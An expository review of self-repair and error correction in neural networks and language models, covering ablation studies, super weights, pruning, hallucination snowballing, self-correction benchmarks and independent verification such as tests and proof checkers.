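If self-repair comes from releasing opposition, a model with less opposition should repair less. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this from models completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Retrieval heads copy "Mary" from earlier in the sentence and raise its score, while suppression heads lower the score of the name with the higher score.

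When Gupta and colleagues removed the ten strongest retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL, other changes in the model offset 0.97 logits of the effect. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 logits, the remaining heads and MLPs for 0.51, and normalisation for the rest. They then removed similar amounts of retrieval from six Pythia models, which differ in size but were trained on the same data in the same order. The table shows how far the lead of "Mary" over "John" fell, both with the main backup heads free to change and with them held at their original output.

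| Model | Contribution removed (logits) | Fall in Mary's lead | Share made up | Fall with backup heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 0.08 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | −0.13 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 0.35 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 1.32 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 0.68 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 0.88 |

Mary's lead grew slightly in the three smallest models. In the two largest, about two-thirds of the damage reached the output. The suppression heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so the largest has much less suppression to release. The largest model's backup heads still help, since Mary's lead would have fallen by 0.88 without them.

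These results show that a network can get better at its task while losing much of its ability to compensate for damage. They don't measure how fragile large models are in general, because they cover only one kind of sentence and the experimenters deliberately left the suppression heads intact.

### Missing layers and a single missing weight

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) removed single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models or swapped neighbouring layers. The models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original accuracy in predicting the next token. Swapping did less harm than removal, and models with more layers were less affected. This last result doesn't contradict Gupta and colleagues, who compared models after equal amounts of damage, because removing one layer damages a 48-layer model less than a 12-layer one.

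Those percentages apply to single tokens. If a damaged model agrees with the original on 90 per cent of tokens, and disagreements are independent, it will reproduce only about 12 per cent of 20-token answers exactly. Many of the other answers may still be correct but worded differently.

The first layer was an exception, because removing it was catastrophic in every model. Swapping the last two layers was also catastrophic in Pythia. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found a much more extreme exception. Removing a single weight from the MLP in layer 2 of Llama-7B (counting from zero) makes the model produce gibberish. They call this a super weight and found between one and six in each model they examined.

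Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the effect in five models. The table combines some of their results with those of Yu and colleagues for Llama-7B. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between, so lower is better. ARC-Easy is a set of four-option science questions, so guessing scores about 25 per cent.

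| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 1 super weight | 5.7 → 1,211 | 75.3% → 39.6% |
| Llama-7B | 7,000 other very large weights | 5.7 → 6.1 | 75.3% → 74.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 super weight | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 super weights | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 largest weights | 12.2 → 12.2 | 76.8% → 76.8% |

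Subramanian and colleagues also zeroed the largest weights in five models that Yu and colleagues hadn't covered, including the Qwen model, and this had no effect. They take this as a sign that super weights aren't universal. But the second row of the table shows that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. Yu and colleagues find super weights by looking for sudden spikes in activity. Nobody has applied that method to the five models, so they may still have super weights.

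Redundancy is uneven because some parts of a network work in parallel and others work in sequence. If 20 parts each add half a logit to the right answer, losing one removes only 5 per cent of the total. Lad and colleagues suspect that the middle layers work this way, as overlapping smaller networks whose contributions add up. The super weight, by contrast, multiplies an already large activation to produce an enormous one, which the running sum carries unchanged through all later layers. Those layers cannot compensate for its loss because they were trained with it present. The first layer is in a similar position, since all the others depend on how it processes the raw tokens.

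Restoring the enormous activation by hand recovered only about 42 per cent of the accuracy that Llama-7B lost when its super weight was removed, so that weight must have other effects too. Ordinary training does not discourage a model from depending on a single weight, because no weight is ever removed during training and so the loss includes no penalty for that dependence.

Models with other designs can also depend heavily on a few components. In mixture-of-experts models, each token passes through only a few of many alternative sub-networks, called experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes a very small group of pivotal experts. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that LLaDA-8B, which generates text by diffusion, falls into repetitive loops when one channel (one position in its lists of activations) is removed. Llama-3.1-8B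 lost only a little accuracy on the same small set of arithmetic problems when its strongest channel was removed.

These models all generalise well, and they store knowledge across billions of shared weights. As expected, this protects them against most damage, but the whole network can still depend on one or two individual weights.

### Fewer inventions after pruning

Engineers prune and quantise networks to make them cheaper to run. Pruning sets weights to zero, and quantisation rounds each weight so that it can be stored with fewer bits. *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared five language models' summaries of news articles, contracts and medical abstracts before and after pruning. The models hallucinated less after pruning, and hallucinations became rarer as the researchers removed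 more weights, up to half of the total. In the paper's example of a hallucination, a model summarising an article about the Bolton-born boxer Amir Khan wrote that he was born in Boston.

The pruned models reused more of the source's words, which probably explains the improvement, since a copied sentence can hardly contradict the article it came from. But the models had become worse at predicting ordinary text. The perplexity of the 7-billion-weight Llama-2 rose from 6.5 to 7.9 with the better pruning methods.

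The pruned models invented less and copied more, which is roughly what the trade-off claim predicts if putting an article into new words counts as generalisation. But pruning didn't affect every model's summaries in the same way. On one set of news articles, one of these methods reduced the overlap between the 7-billion-weight Llama-2's summaries and the reference texts (from 14.0 to 12.5 on a standard measure), but slightly increased it for the 13-billion-weight version (from 15.1 to 15.3).

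Pruning may well hurt a chatbot answering from memory more than a summariser, which has the facts in its input. Gupta and colleagues cite several studies in which compression particularly harmed tasks that depend on stored knowledge. They also cite Dutta and colleagues, who found that a compressed model can keep the same overall accuracy while some right answers become wrong and some wrong ones become right. More reassuringly, Singh and Sajjad found that quantisation to 8 or 4 bits hardly changed calibration, which suggests that confidence falls roughly in step with accuracy, at least on average.

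Severe damage stops a language model from producing false statements as well as true ones. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact Llama-7B gives "cold" a probability of 81 per cent. When its super weight is removed, the most probable next token is "the", at 9 per cent. Removing a model's first layer similarly spreads probability thinly over many tokens. A network in this state doesn't hallucinate in the usual sense, since a plausible falsehood requires fluent language.

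Mild pruning can reduce invented content while leaving summaries useful, but severe damage eliminates both. Neither result shows whether true and false inferences depend on the same weights. A better test would be to prune the models that learned to infer that Raul speaks French and that he codes in Java, and check whether one inference survives more pruning than the other.

Faulty hardware may be more dangerous than pruning, which only sets weights to zero. In half precision, a common 16-bit format for storing weights, flipping the highest bit of the exponent multiplies a typical weight of less than 1 by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. A network that survives the loss of thousands of weights could still fail when one of them becomes that large, so experiments with pruned models are weak evidence that a network will tolerate hardware faults.

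### Protecting the weights that matter

Super weights are easy to protect because there are so few of them. In quantisation, one very large weight widens the rounding steps for every other weight in its block. If a block of weights lies between −0.1 and 0.1, sixteen levels give steps of about 0.013. A single added weight of 1.5 increases the steps to about 0.107, so most of the small weights round to only two or three values. Yu and colleagues set the super weight aside, clip the other outliers, round everything, and then restore the super weight at full precision. This allowed simple rounding to work on much larger blocks than before.

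Engineers can also list the positions in advance. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 texts through OLMo-1B, and the same nine weight positions produced the largest spikes every time. Yu and colleagues found super weights in the same places before and after chatbot training. An engineer could keep spare copies of these weights and regularly compare them with the working ones. A random fault has only about a one in seven billion chance of hitting Llama-7B's single super weight, so this check is more useful against a saboteur who has read the published list. Detecting random faults calls for checksums over all the weights.

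Weights that are important to protect are not necessarily good ones to train. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only OLMo-1B's super weights and other top-ranked weights, its accuracy on ARC-Easy fell to chance. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same layers raised accuracy from 61 to 64 per cent.

Multiple-choice scores can miss severe damage to a compressed model. OLMo-7B still answered 60.5 per cent of the science questions correctly after a change that ruined its ability to predict text. A successful test on a small model also does not guarantee the same result on a larger one. When Gupta and colleagues rounded the retrieval heads to 4 bits, 55 per cent of the damage reached the output in Pythia-410M and 91 per cent in Pythia-12B.

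Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, damaged the input by deleting, replacing or misspelling words in prompts. They then trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's first layer whether its answer would be wrong. On average, the 10 per cent of prompts rated riskiest included about a quarter of all failures, 2.6 times as many as a random 10 per cent would. That is too few to rely on, but the classifier can flag a prompt before the model writes anything.

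### What an ablation fails to reveal

Ablation, or removing a part of a network to find out what it does, can understate that part's importance. A head that contributes heavily to an answer may look irrelevant because other parts make up for its loss, which is called self-repair. This misleads researchers who assume that removing an important part will do a lot of harm, and McGrath and colleagues warn that the more important parts may be the most likely to have their loss made up for. The problem is separate from superposition, because removing heads one by one could give a misleading account of which ones mattered even if every head had one clear function.

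The choice of replacement value matters too. Suppose one of Ahmad and colleagues' core neurons has an activation of 3 for true statements and 1 for false ones. Removing its signal would mean setting it to the neutral value, 2. Setting it to 0 instead moves it twice as far from neutral as a false statement does, which corresponds to λ = −2 on their scale. For another pair of statements with different activations, setting the neuron to 0 would correspond to a different λ.

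Rushing and Nanda are less worried about research that only tries to identify which parts belong to a mechanism. A few parts usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even when their importance is greatly underestimated. Borderline parts are more likely to be misclassified. They suggest replacing a part's output with a realistic value instead of zero, and holding normalisation fixed. Gupta and colleagues go further and measure the removed contribution and each kind of compensation separately, so that self-repair can be added up instead of being a source of error.

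The same problem affects methods that read a network without removing parts of it. If each layer reverses part of what the previous one added, a feature found in one layer may be gone by the next. Patrawala and colleagues think this could be one reason many features found with sparse autoencoders are only weakly related to the text that activates them, and why engineers often have to amplify a feature enormously to change what a model writes.

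### Repair or by-product

Most of the evidence suggests that self-repair is a by-product of how the intact network works. Normalisation compensates for a missing head automatically. Suppression heads and counterweights oppose other parts of the intact network, so removing those parts inevitably changes their effect on the output. The larger Pythia models have weaker suppression and also recover less. Rushing and Nanda add that an ablation can put a network into a state that no text would produce, so some of its response may serve no purpose.

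They also describe a more useful kind of by-product, in which each layer may treat the running sum as a draft answer and correct whatever error remains. If one head fails to copy "Mary", a later head that can also copy it would correct the error. This would explain why some backup heads do the copying themselves in other texts. But Rushing and Nanda note that certain basic heads, such as those that keep track of the previous token, don't seem to have any backup.

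Garg and Beck found something similar for damaged input. They trained small transformers only on intact number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and then overwrote some of the numbers. The larger network still continued half of the sequences correctly when 40 per cent of the numbers were wrong. Disabling all eight attention heads in a single layer made little difference on average, though the network had not been trained for that either. Further training on moderately corrupted sequences raised the share of wrong numbers it could tolerate from 40 to 90 per cent. This did not measurably reduce accuracy on intact sequences, whereas adversarial training on photographs does reduce accuracy.

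Training on a task can also increase self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of one GPT-2 head increased steadily, up to a point, as the model trained on sentences like the one about Mary and John. That fits either explanation, since training could strengthen the backup heads or the opposition between the network's parts. McGrath and colleagues' idea that networks learn to survive breakages during training also remains possible. To test it, researchers could train copies of one network with different numbers of deliberate breakages, and check whether the copies with more breakages repaired themselves better than the extra opposition between their parts would explain.

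## Language models that correct their own mistakes

A language model writes one token at a time, using everything it has written so far as input for the next. One wrong sentence can therefore cause more errors in the rest of an answer, even if the network itself is intact. Self-repair here means that the model corrects its own text, rather than that heads and layers compensate for the loss of others.

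### Explaining why 9677 is not prime

In 2023, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not a prime number, because 13 × 745 = 9677. Both claims are false, since 9677 is prime and 13 × 745 is 9685. In a new conversation, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked GPT-4 and ChatGPT 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. GPT-4 got 16.6 per cent right and ChatGPT 39.9 per cent. Both models began nearly every reply with yes or no, and whenever this was wrong they then justified it. The researchers then asked each model separately about the false claims in its justifications. GPT-4 rejected 87 per cent of them and ChatGPT 67 per cent. These figures may overstate how well the models recognise their own mistakes, since all the claims were false and a model that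 rejected everything would have scored 100 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing. A transformer can do only a limited amount of computation before its first word, too little to search a large number for factors, so that word is often a guess. The model then produces an explanation that fits the guess. When prompted to think step by step before answering, the models made no mistakes on the questions about senators and far fewer on those about primes and flights.

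If a model can recognise its false claims, asking it to review its answers should help. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues had models answer a question, look for problems in the answer, and answer again. In a second version, they stopped the process as soon as an answer matched the answer key.

| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews | Up to two reviews, with answer key |
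|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Reviewing without the key lowered accuracy in every row. Suppose a model is right with probability a, and a review corrects a share r of its wrong answers but spoils a share s of its right ones. Its accuracy afterwards is

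a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r

which is an improvement only if r/s is greater than a/(1 − a). For GPT-4 on school maths, a is 0.955, so a review would have to be more than 21 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. The better a model is, the more discriminating its reviews have to be.

The answer key prevented the model from replacing correct answers with wrong ones, but it also revealed which answers were wrong. The common-sense questions have five options each. If GPT-3.5 had ruled out each answer marked wrong and picked another option at random, two rounds would have raised its score from 75.8 to 87.9 per cent. Most of the gain in that row could therefore have come from the key rather than from the model's reviews.

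### The same mistake in a user's message

A model that doesn't correct a mistake may lack the knowledge to do so, or may have the knowledge and not apply it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests for this difference by placing the same error both in a user's message and, separately, at the start of the model's own reply. In one example, the model explained that 1 + 1 is 2 when the user's message said it was 3, but when the same error was in its own reply, it ended the reply there without correcting it.

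The measure of this gap is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error)/(accuracy after the user's error)

Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent. At that average, a model that recovered from 80 out of 100 errors in users' messages would recover from only about 28 of the same 100 in its own replies. The tests ranged from trivial sums to long solutions containing real mistakes by language models.

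Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent, without any training. Tsui also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 passages of reasoning, many of which included corrections, which reduced its blind spot by 76.0 per cent. The model got better at correcting mathematical errors even though over 98 per cent of the passages were not about mathematics. It had therefore probably learned a habit of checking rather than more mathematics. This habit is rare in ordinary training data for chatbots, where the typical example contains no expressions such as "wait" or "hold on". In two large collections of text by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such expressions in one and 170 in the other.

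A third method changed the network's activity directly. Tsui found a direction in this activity that distinguishes text in the model's reply from text in a user's message. Shifting the activity towards the user's side made two models correct more of their own errors. The word "Wait" hardly moved the activity in this direction, so it must work in some other way.

Every item in these tests contains an error, so doubt never does harm there. In ordinary use, a model that always wrote "Wait" would also reconsider its right answers and could spoil some of them. The 64.5 per cent figure also applies only to errors that an experimenter inserted. When Tsui showed models errors they had made themselves, placed in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent, so presenting the text as somebody else's was not enough for most of these errors.

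### Wrong steps in the working

Reasoning models write out their working, often at length, before they answer. Tsui found little or no blind spot in them. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) ran a larger experiment on nine open reasoning models. They interrupted correct working with a wrong step, an invented fact, random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia, among other things. Each model continued from the interruption eight times, and most models got a majority of the eight right on nearly every problem. After a passage about slavery, one model wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and went back to it.

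Right after an interruption, the models expressed doubt much more often than usual. Rewriting the working in a more assertive style, without changing its content, halved the usual amount of doubt and reduced accuracy more consistently than any of the inserted errors did. But doubt isn't enough for recovery. QwQ-32B recovered on 97 per cent of problems when it took over the disturbed working of a model with 1.5 billion weights. The small model recovered on only 67 per cent when it took over from QwQ, so recovery depended mainly on the ability of the model that finished the problem.

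Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, obtained much worse results. When they made models start with a whole line of thought that was wrong or belonged to another question, accuracy fell by as much as 92 per cent of its original value. The larger models could identify irrelevant thoughts almost perfectly when asked, but usually carried on with them anyway. In 29 of 30 failures that the researchers read, the model paused to check itself, but only for slips within the irrelevant problem. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after wrong lines of thought restored accuracy to at most about half its normal level.

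The two experiments are compatible. Von Recum and colleagues changed one step in the model's own correct working and used only problems that all nine models had already solved, so the earlier steps still led towards the right answer. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the model had not yet written anything about the question, so the inserted text could conflict only with the question itself.

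Language models sometimes recover from a mistake without mentioning it in their working. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into school maths problems. In 55 to 78 per cent of cases, three models of the DeepSeek-R1 family reached a wrong result in their working and then gave the right final answer without mentioning the error.

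The models rarely did this with their own errors. When these three models and a fourth, Qwen3-4B, reached a wrong result in their working without any interference, they gave the right final answer in only about 5 to 11 per cent of cases. Part of the difference arises because an experimenter can insert an error into an easy problem, whereas a model's own errors occur mostly on problems it finds hard. The figure also excludes errors that the models corrected before the end of their working. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that, on one set of competition problems, reasoning models recovered from 40.8 per cent of detected failures, compared with 17.8 per cent for ordinary chatbots. On a set of logic questions, the chatbots recovered more often.

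### What training contributes

Language models begin to learn to correct mistakes during pretraining, before any special training in reasoning. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), by the company Essential AI, tested OLMo-2 models at 40 points during pretraining, using the cue "Wait" and six sets of problems with errors inserted in the working. The models corrected at least one inserted error in 231 of the 240 combinations of training point and problem set, and at least one of their own errors in 154. A single correction is weak evidence of this ability, but accuracy on the inserted errors also rose steadily with the amount of computation used in training (a correlation of 0.76 with its logarithm).

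Later training affects how often a model uses this ability. One difficulty is that a model trained on text with mistakes in it may learn to make the mistakes. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) avoids this by leaving the wrong start out of the loss:

loss = −Σⱼ log P(yⱼ | problem, wrong start, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

where the y's are the tokens of the correct continuation. The model reads the mistake but learns only to write what should follow it.

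Training a model to recover from mistakes doesn't seem to harm its ordinary problem-solving, though the evidence is thin. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one copy of a small model on problems with a flawed first step, and gave another copy the same training without the flaws. Both solved 41 of 100 normal problems. On 100 problems with flawed starts, the copy trained on flaws solved 24 and the other solved 19, a gap that chance could easily produce.

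*First Try Matters* (2025) found that training on text with more self-checking mainly improved a model's first answer, more than its ability to correct mistakes. Passages where the checking overturned a wrong answer were no more useful than passages where it confirmed a right one. This conflicts with Tsui's fine-tuning result, unless learning to correct planted errors helps little with natural ones.

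Training models to judge solutions has a clearer effect on self-correction. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models trained to check answers became much better at catching and correcting errors partway through a solution, while models trained only to produce answers barely improved at this.

### A check that doesn't share the mistake

To correct a mistake, a model needs some sign that its answer is wrong, and that sign must be at least partly independent of whatever caused the mistake. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 answers wrong. A check that misses one error in ten leaves two wrong answers undetected. If the check relies on the same false belief as the answers and misses nine errors in ten, it leaves 18 undetected.

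A model's check of a factual answer can be partly independent of the answer itself, because recognising a fact is easier than recalling it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight models on invented facts and found that the models could confirm a fact before they could produce it. Self-checking is most useful at intermediate levels of training, because models with too little training could do neither and models with enough could usually do both. GPT 5.4 was at this intermediate stage for basketball results from around 2013. It gave the right score 50 per cent of the time, accepted a right score 80 per cent of the time and rejected a wrong one 88 per cent of the time. If it checked its own answers equally well, it would accept 40 right answers and six wrong ones out of 100, so 87 per cent of the accepted answers would be right.

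That estimate is probably optimistic. In tests with medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models accept their own wrong answers more readily than wrong answers from other models. *Variation in Verification* (2025) adds that weak models' errors are easier to catch because those models often contradict themselves. As models improve, the errors that remain are harder to detect.

Asking other models is of limited help because models often make the same mistakes. If 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 99.6 per cent of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model reached 90.5 per cent. When models missed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. *Correlated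 Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models share more of their errors than inaccurate ones do, so choosing more accurate models as checkers also makes the checks less independent.

A network's internal activity can also reveal its errors, but this may not help to correct them. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used this activity to distinguish wrong reasoning from right with an AUROC of 0.95, although the models reported nearly the same confidence in both. The researchers could not use this signal to correct the errors. It was already fairly accurate after the first step (AUROC 0.79), so it may partly reflect the question's difficulty, which doesn't help to locate a mistake.

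Running a program can give a language model evidence from outside itself about whether its work is correct. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten AI agents that carry out tasks by typing commands and can test their own work. The agents tested almost every solution, and their success rate rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the last. When a test reported an error, the solution was wrong 93 per cent of the time. But the tests detected only 61 per cent of wrong solutions, and the agents repaired about half of the ones detected, so about 30 per cent of wrong solutions were corrected. When a test found no error, the solution was correct only 52 per cent of the time.

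The result of a test doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs, but the agent decides what to test, so if it has misunderstood the task, it can write a test with the same misunderstanding and pass it. Retrieval, or looking things up in documents, can supply facts that self-review can't, such as a stranger's birthday. But it has a similar weakness because, as Davidson and colleagues point out, the model still has to judge which document to believe, and language models write a growing share of the documents.

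Proof checkers give the most independent signal of whether a model has made a mistake. These programs accept a mathematical proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, regardless of how the model found the proof or how confident it was. Because the checker rejects every invalid proof, the model can guess freely. However, a checker can't tell whether the formal statement means what its author intended, and it can't verify facts outside mathematics, such as a person's birthday.

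### Does correction fail on the same inputs?

Correction depends heavily on the ability to generalise. It improves with pretraining, and QwQ could correct working that a smaller model could not. It also tends to fail where the first attempt failed, as the low recovery rates for natural errors suggest. But the two abilities differ. Adding one word can make a model correct an error it would otherwise have left, without any change to its weights, and training in checking improves correction far more than training in answering does.

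GPT-4 could both produce a false claim about 13 × 745 and reject it, so something besides the facts of the world distinguished that claim from a true one. This counts against the second half of the identity claim for errors of this kind. It does not refute the common-cause claim, because the model starts correcting itself only after its first answer.

Correction can also turn a false answer into a right one, whereas declining to answer only withholds it. A model with a proof checker can therefore output more results that are both new and correct, and no invalid proofs. This is evidence against the trade-off claim when the model and checker are treated as one system. The network alone still produces the false attempts, and may produce more of them as it tries more ideas.

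Self-review should help least when the network has no information that contradicts the error. For example, a model may use a learned association between Paris and Java to infer that Raul codes in Java. When the model reviews this answer, the same association will probably lead it to confirm the error, so finding the mistake would require asking Raul.
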